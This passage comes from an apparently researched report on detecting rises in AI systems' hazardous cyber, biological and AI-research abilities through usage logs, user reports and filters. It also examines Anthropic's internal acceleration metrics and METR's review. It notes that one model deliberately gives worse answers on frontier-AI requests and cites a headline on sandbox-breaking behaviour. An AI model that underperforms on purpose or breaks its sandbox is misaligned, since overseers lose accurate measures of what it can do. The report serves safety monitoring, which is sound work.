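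Developers were already testing related skills. OpenAI's system card for o3, published more than a year before the wave of solutions, lists cryptography among the hacking-competition puzzles used to test the model. Those puzzles are designed to have an answer, though, and part of the skill in 2026 was deciding which of many old ciphers was worth the effort. Solving old ciphers gives a developer a good reason to check whether a model can break modern encryption, but doesn't show that it can.

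A developer that tested an older checkpoint on such messages for comparison would need ciphers whose solutions weren't online, since the training data and web search results may now include the published answers.

### Comparing reports before and after an update

Drug regulators have a similar problem with side effects. Doctors and patients report them voluntarily, so nobody knows how many cases go unreported. One common tool is the proportional reporting ratio, which compares a side effect's share of all reports about one drug with its share of reports about other drugs. An AI operator could compare the reports that follow an update with those that came before:

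ratio = (reports of the ability after ÷ all reports after) ÷ (reports of the ability before ÷ all reports before)

Suppose 12 of the 2,000 reports after an update describe a particular ability, compared with 10 of the 10,000 before it. The shares are 0.6% and 0.1%, so the ratio is 6. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.6 to 14. This example meets a common rule in drug safety, which flags a ratio of at least 2 if there are three or more cases and the difference is statistically significant.

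The ratio is useful because it doesn't depend on the total number of reports. If the update doubles the number of users and every kind of report doubles, the ratio stays at 1. But publicity about one ability can raise the ratio even if the system hasn't changed. If a news story made users six times as likely to report this ability, and no more likely to report anything else, the ratio would be 6.

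Unrelated reports can also hide a real change. If the same update causes an outage and 2,000 extra complaints, the ability's share falls to 0.3% and the ratio to 3. Chance also causes false flags. An operator that tracks 500 abilities with a 1% false-alarm rate can expect about five after each update.

The ratio works worst for a completely new ability, because with no earlier reports the calculation divides by zero. Statisticians often avoid this by adding half a case to each count, but then a single report after the update gives a ratio of about 15. It makes more sense for someone to read every first report of a potentially hazardous ability, whatever the ratio.

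A high ratio therefore identifies something to test but isn't proof by itself. Testing is easier than in medicine because the operator can give the same task to the old and new versions of the system, with and without memory. If only the new version succeeds over repeated attempts, the system has changed, but if both succeed, the last assessment may have missed the ability.

### Where reports go

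Most AI products have rating buttons or feedback forms. These mainly attract complaints, since a user whose task unexpectedly works has little reason to write in. During early trials of GPT-4V, a pilot app for blind and low-vision people grew to 16,000 users. The system card says these users drew attention to invented details, errors and limitations. OpenAI also sampled what more than a thousand other early testers asked the model to do, and used the results to refine its evaluations. An operator looking for growth in capability could sample requests in the same way after release, and add a question to its feedback form about whether the system did something the user thought it couldn't.

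Bounty programmes pay outsiders to find security flaws, and some AI developers also pay for ways around their safeguards. These programmes usually don't pay for discovering that a system has become good at something. Researchers can also report what they find to the developer privately before publishing, as security researchers do with software flaws. This works best if the developer names a contact, promises a response time and agrees not to suspend accounts for good-faith testing.

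People shared their discoveries about photos and ciphers on blogs, social media and hobbyist websites, so an operator that read only its own feedback forms could easily have missed them. Someone has to follow the places where enthusiasts compare results, such as Tomokiyo's website, which would have been a better source on ciphers than millions of satisfaction ratings.

Some reports should go to government as well as to the developer. In 2024 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, proposed a system for reporting dual-use capabilities, which are useful for both legitimate and harmful purposes. Developers, outside testers and others would send evidence to a government coordinator, who would pass it to agencies that could prepare defences. This could help when an ability appears in several companies' models at about the same time, as codebreaking did. But the coordinator would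 need technical staff to check the reports. Otherwise, publicity could overwhelm it with claims about abilities that developers had known about for years.

### When the finder has a reason to stay silent

User reports may be most common for the abilities that matter least. Someone who solves a Napoleonic cipher with an AI system will want everyone to know, but someone who finds that the system can break into bank networks may want to use that ability, and telling the developer would risk losing access. A business might also keep quiet about an ability that gives it an advantage over competitors, and a well-meaning user might worry that describing a dangerous request will get their account suspended.

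This is a serious objection, but it is weaker when many people could discover the same ability. If each person who discovers it has an independent 5% chance of reporting it, there is a 60% chance that none of ten people will report it. With 100 people, that chance falls below 1%. Hacking skills would probably show up in the work of many legitimate security testers, some of whom would want the developer to know. Far fewer people could recognise a dangerous advance in biology, and they might reasonably hesitate to describe it on a public form.

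Users are less likely to report an unexpected ability when a system keeps what it learns in a private memory store. If it learns a hazardous skill from one customer's work, that customer's staff may be the only people who can see it, and a confidentiality agreement may stop them from discussing it. The developer may still detect misuse in its own logs, but it can't treat a lack of reports as evidence that the ability is absent. User reports can justify reassessing the system early, but a lack of them never justifies a delay.

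## Whether success at ordinary work tracks hazardous ability

Usage logs mostly record harmless work, while a safety assessment is meant to find abilities that could cause severe harm. To use a rise in users' task success as evidence of such abilities, an operator has to infer first that the system's general ability has probably risen, and then that its hazardous ability has probably risen with it. The third premise holds only if both inferences do.

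AI developers already use general ability as a guide to hazardous ability. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an account of industry practice, describes how they compare a new model with one they have already judged safe. They choose tests of general skills, such as mathematical reasoning, that correlate strongly with performance in specialised areas, so they don't have to test every hazardous area exhaustively. But the Forum warns that two models can do equally well on general tests even when one has improved in a narrow area that matters for harm.

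### Correlations across models

Users' votes provide some evidence for the first step. On the website Chatbot Arena, people put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. *Frontier Lag* (2026) compared the resulting ratings with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that the research group Epoch AI calculates from dozens of benchmarks. Across 53 models the correlation was 0.93, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. This is only loose support, because people also vote for answers that merely please them, and a vote doesn't show that the model completed a task.

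Test scores generally rise together too. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, analysed data on 39 models and eight benchmarks and found that all 28 pairs of benchmarks were positively correlated. Epoch AI puts the median correlation between two benchmarks at 0.73.

The most direct evidence for the second step is from 2024, so it is a little old. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues scored the general capability of 26 chat models by weighting 12 benchmarks so that the combined score varied as much as possible between models. They then compared this score with results on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone build weapons or carry out cyberattacks. The rank correlation was 0.88 for biology, 0.81 for chemistry and 0.86 for cybersecurity. Two ordinary capability benchmarks correlated at only 0.68 on average, so hazardous knowledge was at least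 as closely tied to general ability as most harmless skills were.

These correlations probably overstate how well the inference works for small changes. The 26 models ranged from a tiny Qwen model to a far larger Mixtral one, and almost any test would rank those two the same way. If r is the correlation in a wide sample, and a narrower sample has a spread of general ability u times as large, then with the same scatter around the trend

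correlation in the narrow sample = r × u ÷ √(1 − r² + r²u²)

A correlation of 0.87 falls to 0.33 when the standard deviation of one variable shrinks to a fifth of its full value. An operator watching one system for a few months sees a similarly narrow range.

Correlations based on only a few models can also be unreliable. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found that one measure of agents' safety correlated at 0.85 with general knowledge in the first nine models tested, but at only 0.16 once there were 20. *FUSE* (2026) compared 12 models' hazardous knowledge of biology and chemistry with the harm in their answers. The correlation was 0.47, with a confidence interval from −0.22 to 0.85, which is compatible with a strong link or none.

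The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, estimates in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that the length of hacking tasks that leading models complete with 80% reliability doubled every 4.7 months between late 2024 and February 2026. For comparison, METR's data on software tasks imply a doubling every 4.2 months. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, found a doubling time of 5.7 months for offensive cyber tasks at a 50% success rate, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. In AISI's tests, models have also overtaken people with PhDs on biology questions and gone from completing just over 10% of apprentice-level cyber tasks to half.

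Similar growth rates are weaker evidence of a link than they seem, because any two abilities that improve steadily over the same years will appear linked. A better test is whether models that are behind on general ability are equally far behind on hazardous ability. In 2026, the best models with downloadable weights were on average four months behind the best closed ones on Epoch AI's general index. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two open-weight models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. The two lags are about the same, as expected if hazardous ability tracks general ability, though the cyber figure is based on only two models.

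Meta's Code World Model, which specialises in programming, is a possible counterexample. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) found it no better than other open models at cybersecurity tasks, and sometimes worse. Skill at writing code may therefore not be enough for hacking. But the result would be stronger evidence if Meta had also tried to draw out the model's offensive ability with further training, which it left for later.

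### Why scores rise together

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* gives two explanations for the correlations between benchmark scores. One is that a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a model that improves will improve at everything. The other is that models have many separate abilities, which developers train all at once because customers want them all. Either explanation would produce much the same benchmark scores.

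Epoch AI found a little evidence for separate abilities. After it removed the general factor, a weaker pattern remained in which Claude models did well at agent tasks and less well at vision and advanced mathematics. This matches what Anthropic was thought to be focusing on.

If one underlying ability supports both skills, months of practice at bookkeeping might make a system that learns from its users slightly better at hacking. If the skills are separate, that practice would improve only bookkeeping, and the correlation seen across models would disappear because no developer is training the other skills at the same time.

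### How Mythos Preview became good at hacking

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, is strong evidence that general improvement can produce hazardous skill. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to hack. They attribute its hacking abilities to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which they say made it better at both repairing and exploiting software flaws.

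In one test, models tried to write working exploits for flaws that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found in the Firefox browser. An exploit is a program that uses a flaw to make software do what an attacker wants. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. In another test, on roughly a thousand open-source projects, Mythos Preview took complete control of the program's execution on ten fully patched targets, which Opus 4.6 had never done.

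Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 cyber benchmarks and put Mythos around seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months, so the jump was real. Anthropic's explanation for the jump is harder to check, since outsiders can't see the training data and a model may learn a lot about exploits from ordinary work on buggy code. Even so, an operator can't assume that a system will stay harmless just because nobody is teaching it to attack.

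The rise in working exploits was also far larger than any plausible rise in ordinary task success. One likely reason is that an exploit fails if any of its steps fails. Suppose an attack has ten steps and the system completes each as reliably as it completes simple programming jobs. A small rise in that reliability could then produce a much larger proportional rise in the attack's success rate.

| Success on each step | Success on the whole attack |
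|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 90% | 35% |

The first 20-point gain in ordinary success barely affects the attack, but the second has a very large effect. An operator who had seen only the first gain might conclude that ordinary success has little to do with hacking.

A later checkpoint of Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated attacks on company networks. It succeeded in six of ten attempts at one and three of ten at the other, which no model had completed before. AISI concludes that its estimates can change meaningfully between versions of the same model, without a new release. The improvement presumably came from the developer's training and not from use.

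### Growth within one learning system

Even if models that do better at ordinary work also tend to have more hazardous ability, a system that gets better at its own job may have learned only things specific to that job. In Tablan and colleagues' experiment, agents got better at customer service for a simulated bank by storing rules about its procedures, none of which would help anyone attack the bank's computers.

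The opposite can also happen. In Barez's hypothetical example, CodeBot learns exploitation techniques from legitimate security researchers. The table compares these cases using invented numbers.

| What changes | Ordinary success | Success on hazardous tests |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 10% |
| The operator switches to a better general model | 75% | 35% |
| The system memorises a company's procedures | 75% | 10% |
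| The system learns from security researchers | 60.2% | 35% |

From ordinary success alone, an operator couldn't distinguish the second case from the third, and would miss the fourth.

The 0.2-point rise in the last row comes from dilution. Suppose security work is 0.5% of all tasks, and the system's success at it rises from 20% to 60% while everything else stays the same. The overall rate rises by

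0.5% × (60 − 20) = 0.2 percentage points

The operator would need nearly a million sessions in each of the two periods to have an 80% chance of detecting that rise. A large company has that many, but other changes would still obscure the rise. In the earlier example, a growing share of long-standing users by itself raised the success rate by 1.2 points, six times as much.

If the operator tracks security work separately, about 30 such tasks per period are enough, which means 6,000 sessions per period at the same share. This requires far fewer sessions, but it works only if the category is narrow enough. If exploit-writing makes up a twentieth of security work and nothing else improves, success in the whole category rises by two percentage points. Very narrow categories may be missing from reports, however, because privacy rules often remove rare activities.

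How far learning spreads from one job to another probably also depends on the system. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that models struggled to learn from experience on a benchmark based on a complex board game. But newer models seem to make better use of notes they have saved. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a file-based memory improved Fable 5's play in a card game three times as much as it improved Opus 4.8's. Neither result shows whether learning one job improves performance at another.

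An operator could test directly whether ordinary success tracks hazardous ability by keeping monthly copies of a learning system, including its memory, and running hazardous-capability tests on a few of them. If scores on those tests rose along with ordinary success, telemetry would be a reasonable guide for that system. If they didn't, the operator would know not to rely on correlations from other models.

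### What refusals and filters hide

The logs also miss some hazardous abilities because many systems refuse dangerous requests. A refusal is recorded as a failure or left out, even if the system could have done the task. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports an extreme example from a test of troubleshooting in biology laboratories. OpenAI's released models scored about 0%, compared with roughly 20% for human experts, because they always refused to answer.

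Some products send certain requests to another model instead of refusing them. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable 5, the version for general use, has classifiers that look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. When the classifiers flag a request, the older Opus 4.8 responds. Anthropic says this happens in fewer than 5% of sessions, and that in the company's tests the classifiers stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on offensive cyber tasks. On one benchmark listed by Epoch AI, which tests complete cyberattacks, Mythos 5 scored 36.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 16.6%. A log of Fable 5's cyber sessions would therefore mostly record the weaker model's work.

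If f is the share of requests that the filter redirects, the success rate in the logs is

logged rate = (1 − f) × main model's rate + f × fallback model's rate

The invented figures below assume that redirected requests are as hard as the others.

| Case | Share redirected | Main model | Fallback model | Logged rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 80% | 40% | 20% | 24% |
| Main model improves | 80% | 70% | 20% | 30% |
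| Filter redirects 55% fewer requests | 36% | 40% | 20% | 32.8% |
| Main model improves, filter redirects everything | 100% | 70% | 20% | 20% |

Loosening the filter raises the logged rate more than a 30-point gain in ability does. A more permissive system can therefore look more capable, and a large gain in ability may not change the logged rate at all.

Developers do make large changes to their filters. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% in August, while still barring work in areas such as virology and toxicology. Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026).

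Filters affect harmless work too. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (2026), the blogger paddo points out that Anthropic published scores for both Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which have identical weights. Fable scored 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, because its cyber safeguards interfered with tasks that weren't about cybersecurity. A developer that removed this interference could see ordinary success rise by several points and mistake the rise for a gain in capability.

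To avoid these errors, an operator has to record every refusal and redirection, and which model produced each answer. It can then calculate the success rate using only requests the main model handled, and mark the date of each filter change. But that rate still doesn't measure ability on the blocked tasks, which need separate tests without the filters. British and American government testers ran such tests when they compared closed models with the open model Kimi K3 in July 2026, as *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes.

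A change in how often a model refuses requests also doesn't show whether its ability has changed, since a model may become more willing to do harm without becoming better at it, or better at it without becoming more willing. *PropensityBench* (2025) measured how readily models used hazardous tools under pressure, and found a correlation of only about 0.10 between their Chatbot Arena ratings and their safety.

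### Harmless tasks that use the same skills

An operator can estimate hazardous ability more closely by tracking success at permitted work that needs many of the same skills. The best tasks to track differ by hazard area.

| Hazard area | Harmless proxy | How close it is | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Authorised repair and testing of software flaws | Close, especially when the work includes proving that a flaw is exploitable | Attacks on defended systems |
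| Biological weapons | Planning and troubleshooting permitted laboratory work | Moderate | Physical skill, materials and the most sensitive topics |
| Automated AI research | Everyday machine-learning engineering | Very close | Choosing worthwhile questions and judging results |

In cybersecurity, success at fixing software flaws is a plausible proxy for the ability to exploit them, but it could miss a jump in that ability. According to Anthropic's *Defense at the pace threats now demand*, Mozilla, which makes Firefox, shipped 271 extra fixes in April with Mythos Preview's help, more than 20 times its monthly average. Yet a month before announcing that model, Anthropic had described Opus 4.6 as far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. The success rate for repair could already have been high while the rate for exploitation was near zero, leaving little room for the repair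 rate to rise when models became able to exploit flaws.

Counts of repaired flaws also depend on how much effort goes into finding them. Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in usage credits, so Epoch AI considers it unclear how much better Mythos Preview was at finding flaws on a fixed budget. In curl, a heavily checked piece of software, the model found one minor vulnerability. An operator would learn more from how often authorised testers can get a model to produce a working demonstration of a known flaw, since Mythos Preview was clearly much better at this.

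Such a demonstration still differs from a real attack, because real targets have defenders. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes its own test, in which a model has to break into isolated practice systems and retrieve a hidden piece of text. For the same reason, the report treats success on this test as necessary for real offensive ability but not as proof of it.

Filters make these proxies hard to observe among ordinary users, but some vetted organisations have access to the less restricted model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences. Success among their members would be a better signal than success among the general public, provided the operator accounts for new members, since early members may be unusually skilled.

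Proxies are less reliable in biology, even though the relevant knowledge rises with general ability. Liu and colleagues found that models with high scores for general and biological capability tended to be better at spotting errors in laboratory procedures. Anthropic reports that Mythos-class models beat specialised protein models at one step in designing viruses for gene therapy, without explicit training for it. But *ABC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on biology tasks, found that leading models scored perfectly on some well-documented laboratory work and did worst on a problem with no published method. An operator watching routine work could therefore see the success rate stay near 100% while the system was still improving at original work.

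*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a study in which non-experts with an AI model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible procedure for work with viruses. Yet in a laboratory trial with 153 participants, access to models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether people completed a series of steps. A model judge reading transcripts would have seen only the better procedures, because laboratory results come long after the conversation ends. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) argues that benchmark gains should affect governance thresholds only if they also show experimental capability. That standard is sensible for deciding whether to restrict a system, but too strict for deciding whether to test it again, since an improvement in written procedures could be reason enough.

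In AI research, success at ordinary work measures hazardous ability almost directly, because speeding up a training program or running an experiment is itself part of what an assessor worries about. A developer can observe this work among its own staff, as Anthropic does when it measures how much of its research Claude leads. Customer data may be less useful. *Behold Mythos!*, a DeepLearning.AI article, says Fable 5 deliberately gives worse answers to requests about building cutting-edge AI, so a judge could record failures at tasks the model can do.

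METR found that models are weaker at work that needs judgement, so success at engineering can also overstate progress in research. A developer should therefore score how well a system chooses experiments separately from how well it runs them, and have researchers score the choices by hand.

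## Whether usage signals come before or after hazardous ability

Even a signal that closely tracks hazardous ability is of little use if it arrives after the harm. The fourth premise was that the signal comes early enough, which depends on how fast the system is changing and how long its developer takes to respond.

### The order of ability, test and usage

Three dates matter. The ability date is the first day the system, with its tools and memory, could do a hazardous task if a capable person asked it to. Nobody observes this date directly. The test date is the first day a planned assessment would find the ability, so it depends on the developer's schedule and on how hard the testers try. The usage date is the day a change in the logs becomes large enough to notice.

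Suppose a coding agent keeps notes on its work, and by 1 March those notes enable it to break into a typical company network. Security testers who use the agent begin to succeed at jobs that used to fail, and the operator's figures show this by 20 April. The usage signal therefore comes after the ability but before the next full assessment on 1 June. If the operator had scheduled that assessment for 5 March, it would have come before the usage signal.

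Neither tests nor usage logs can detect a hazardous ability before it exists, so usage can give advance warning only through something else, such as success at ordinary programming, that improves as a system approaches the hazardous ability. That link is fairly strong across models but unproven within a single system as it learns. The deployment overhang also delays the signal, because when users ask for less than the system can do, what it has learned takes longer to show up in usage.

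### How much warning a developer needs

A signal gives enough warning if

lead time > time to collect data + time to recognise the change + time to retest + time to add safeguards

Suppose the developer needs two weeks to collect enough sessions and four weeks to rule out other causes, such as new users or a more lenient judge. The full reassessment takes another four weeks, and adding safeguards takes two. These hypothetical delays total 12 weeks, so the safeguards are ready four weeks early if the hazardous ability arrives 16 weeks after the signal starts to rise, but four weeks late if it arrives after eight.

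Real delays could easily be longer. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That was a broader job than repeating a set of tests, but if a reassessment took as long, the total in the example would be 19 weeks.

The developer can also save time by starting to retest while it is still looking for the cause. In the example, this cuts the total from 12 weeks to eight. But some retests will turn out to be unnecessary, because the cause was a new group of customers or a change in scoring.

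### When testing comes first

The developer can test a frozen model before any customer has access to it. Anthropic's tests showed how good Claude Mythos Preview was at writing exploits, and waiting for customers to discover this would have been slower and more dangerous. For a frozen model, usage data will normally lag behind a thorough assessment.

Some measurements come earlier still, such as pretraining loss, which measures how well a model compresses text after the first stage of its training. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after that stage. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed limits, based partly on loss, that a company would not cross until it could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

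But pretraining loss doesn't depend on the later reinforcement learning that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems, so it can't show what a model gains from that training. It is even less useful for a system that learns by saving notes to memory, because the underlying model, and therefore its pretraining loss, stays the same as the notes accumulate.

Testing can also miss an ability that users find, because users make many more attempts. Suppose a frozen model succeeds at a hazardous task once in 10,000 attempts. Testers who make 1,000 attempts have about a 10% chance of seeing a success, while users who make a million attempts will see about 100. Skilled testers narrow this gap by looking for prompts and tools that make success more likely, so their effort matters as much as the date of the test.

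### When usage comes before the next test

A learning system can gain an ability the week after it passes its assessment. Usage data may not show the new ability immediately, but they can still show it before the next scheduled test.

Suppose a developer reassesses its system every 26 weeks and the hazardous ability appears in week 6. Without a usage trigger, the developer starts testing in week 26, finishes in week 30 and has safeguards in place in week 32, so the system is hazardous and unprotected for 26 weeks. If the usage signal starts to rise in week 8 and the developer has safeguards in place 12 weeks later, in week 20, the unprotected period falls to 14 weeks.

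Retesting and adding safeguards take the same time either way, so they drop out of the comparison:

weeks saved = week of the next scheduled test − (week the signal rises + weeks to collect data and recognise the change)

Here that is 26 − (8 + 6) = 12 weeks. The trigger helps whenever the signal rises more than six weeks before the next test. A developer that could run a full assessment every six weeks would gain nothing from the trigger.

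This is a much lower standard than giving advance warning, and usage data are more likely to meet it. Whether 14 unprotected weeks are acceptable depends on the hazard. A few months of slightly better phishing emails would be much less serious than a few months in which people could get help with a biological weapon.

### Why a sudden jump leaves little warning

The lead time is the growth remaining between the signal and hazardous ability, divided by the speed of growth. If a system is eight points short of hazardous ability on a capability scale and gains half a point a week, the developer has 16 weeks. If it gains one point a week, the developer has only eight weeks, which is too short for a response that takes 12. A trigger that gave enough warning last year can therefore come too late this year just because progress has sped up.

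Hazardous ability can also rise abruptly while the ordinary skill behind it rises steadily, as in the earlier example of a ten-step attack. Suppose reliability on each step rises by one percentage point a week, and the developer considers the system hazardous when it completes 35% of attacks, which takes 90% reliability. A trigger set at 80% reliability, where 11% of attacks succeed, gives ten weeks' warning. A trigger set at 75%, where 6% succeed, gives 15 weeks. But some systems that reach 75% will never reach 90%, so the earlier trigger causes more false alarms.

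If the same update produces both the usage signal and the hazardous ability, the signal gives no lead time. Nobody could have predicted from customers' use of Opus 4.6 how many more Firefox exploits Mythos Preview would produce. But that jump came with a new model, so the developer could test for it before release. An operator could cause a similar jump by merging the notes of a thousand customers into one shared store, but it would know when the merge was going to happen and could test first.

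Unplanned jumps are harder to deal with. An agent might save one piece of code that turns a whole class of failures into successes for every user who shares its store. The operator would see this in the logs only afterwards, and could not ensure that ordinary users benefited before dangerous ones.

### Success on hard tasks inside Anthropic

AI research inside Anthropic is the best-documented case of usage figures rising alongside a potentially hazardous ability. The company uses Claude to help build later versions of Claude. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that a system able to design its own successor could increase the risk of people losing control.

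Unlike in a deployment where one system keeps learning, staff in this case switched to a series of new models during the period, and those models probably account for much of the improvement. The figures can show whether usage rises before a developer recognises that a model has reached a threshold, but not how well an operator would notice a single system learning without any announcement.

In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, held 53 interviews and studied their use of Claude Code. From then until December, the success rate on staff's most challenging tasks doubled, and the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The success rate is for sessions at the highest of four levels of complexity. Claude assigned these levels and decided whether each session had succeeded.

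It reported the doubling without the underlying rates, and a rise from 10% to 20% would mean something quite different from a rise from 40% to 80%. The fall in interventions makes the result more persuasive, because staff evidently weren't getting better results by correcting Claude more often. But they may have been getting better at explaining what they wanted.

A later series gives actual success rates for tasks grouped as trivial, routine, substantial or open-ended. Claude's success rate on open-ended tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one such task, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude some text and access to the computers. Claude traced the fault to an obscure debugging setting in about two hours. Anthropic estimates this would normally have taken two to three days.

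A Claude judge counts a session as successful only if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections. This standard is strict, but it makes the success rate depend on how often staff correct the agent. Suppose the judge treats every correction as needed. If 70 of 100 sessions end well, but staff corrected the agent in 40 of those 70, the success rate is 30%. If 20 of those 40 sessions needed no corrections, and staff stop making corrections in such sessions, the rate rises to 50% with no change in Claude.

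Anthropic also warns that changes in workload can cause short-term fluctuations. But only an enormous shift in work or habits could explain a rise of 50 points, and performance also improved on two tests with fixed material.

In one test, which Anthropic repeats with each model release, Claude is given code that trains a small AI model and must make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The size of the speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code is, so the 52-fold result is a poor guide to real training runs, but the comparison between models is fair. The test also doesn't need anyone to judge the results, because they are measured in running time.

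The other test concerns judgement. Anthropic found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour. It showed models only the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared each model's suggestion with the researcher's choice. It rated Opus 4.5's suggestion better 51% of the time in November 2025, and Mythos Preview's better 64% of the time in April 2026.

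Those moments were chosen because the researcher had gone wrong, so the result doesn't mean Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's staff. At 127 other moments, where the researcher had made a strong choice, models won only about 20% of the time. With 129 cases, each percentage has a margin of error of eight or nine points, so the 13-point gain is fairly weak evidence of improvement.

### How much research Claude leads

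Anthropic has also estimated that the share of its AI research and development led by Claude rose from under 1% in February 2026 to about 26% in August. The estimate uses a scale proposed by Epoch AI, which runs from no AI involvement through assistance, collaboration and leadership to full autonomy. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, explains that the step from collaboration to leadership is a concern because AI would then make more of the consequential decisions, such as which direction research should take.

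*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix), describes how Anthropic measured AI involvement in its model-development work. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents for July 2026. It grouped them into 542 categories at different levels of detail, including 378 at the finest level. Claude then investigated how people did each kind of task and how much AI was involved, and a separate Claude rated the degree of automation. By August, more than 90% of the work was at the level of collaboration or above, and none of it was fully autonomous.

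Because the index counts work above a cut-off, it can rise suddenly even when AI improves gradually. Suppose a quarter of all tasks sit just below the level at which AI leads, and a slightly better model moves them just above it. The index would rise by 25 percentage points, although AI's role in each task had barely changed. The rise from 1% to 26% is still informative, but it doesn't mean that Claude became 26 times as capable a researcher.

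Extending such a series into the future is also risky. If the share started at 1% and keeps gaining 25 points every six months, it reaches 51% in February 2027. If it follows an S-shaped curve instead, with the odds multiplying by the same factor as before, it reaches about 92% by then. The two published values fit both forecasts equally well.

Claude does the rating for the success series, the next-step test and the index, so if its ratings became more generous, all three could rise together. Anthropic reports that METR compared Claude's estimates of how long tasks would take people with known times from an earlier study of developers and found that they were correlated, which is somewhat reassuring. But a model can be good at estimating time and still be too lenient about success, or too ready to conclude that an AI led the work. Having staff rate a small sample by hand in both February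 and August would have been a more direct check.

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to give independent evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk teams and to have them monitor figures like these.

### The August risk report and METR's estimate

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI-accelerated research. The threshold applies if the company observes or expects the acceleration. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two.

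*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that an unpublished version was more cautious about that limit, with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor was above two. METR, which read the unpublished version, calculated that one of its leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

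METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but METR thinks they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

On the same day, 5 November, METR published the results of its eleven weeks at Anthropic. Most of the team concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

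Part of the evidence is a slope ratio for scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains the method, which fits one straight line to the scores before a chosen date and another to the scores after it, then divides the later slope by the earlier one. METR's main estimate of the ratio was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. A ratio of 1.9 would mean, for example, that scores rose by 10 points a year before the date and 19 points a year after it.

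That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable assumptions gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

Unreleased models also make it much harder to argue that there was a single step up at Mythos and no lasting change of pace. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could argue this. METR dated the internal models by when most Anthropic employees could use them, and a model that the company never releases produces no customer telemetry. For research ability, staff usage is therefore the earlier signal and sometimes the only one.

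Readers cannot verify much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid speeding up other developers. It adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing everything might not have resolved the question.

Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold. It based this on the progress it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

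### What the usage data showed first

The table compares the dates of these findings with 15 July 2026, the date of the models that METR thought had plausibly crossed the threshold. If a model did cross it, that could have happened earlier or later.

| Event | Date | Weeks from 15 July |
|---|---|---|
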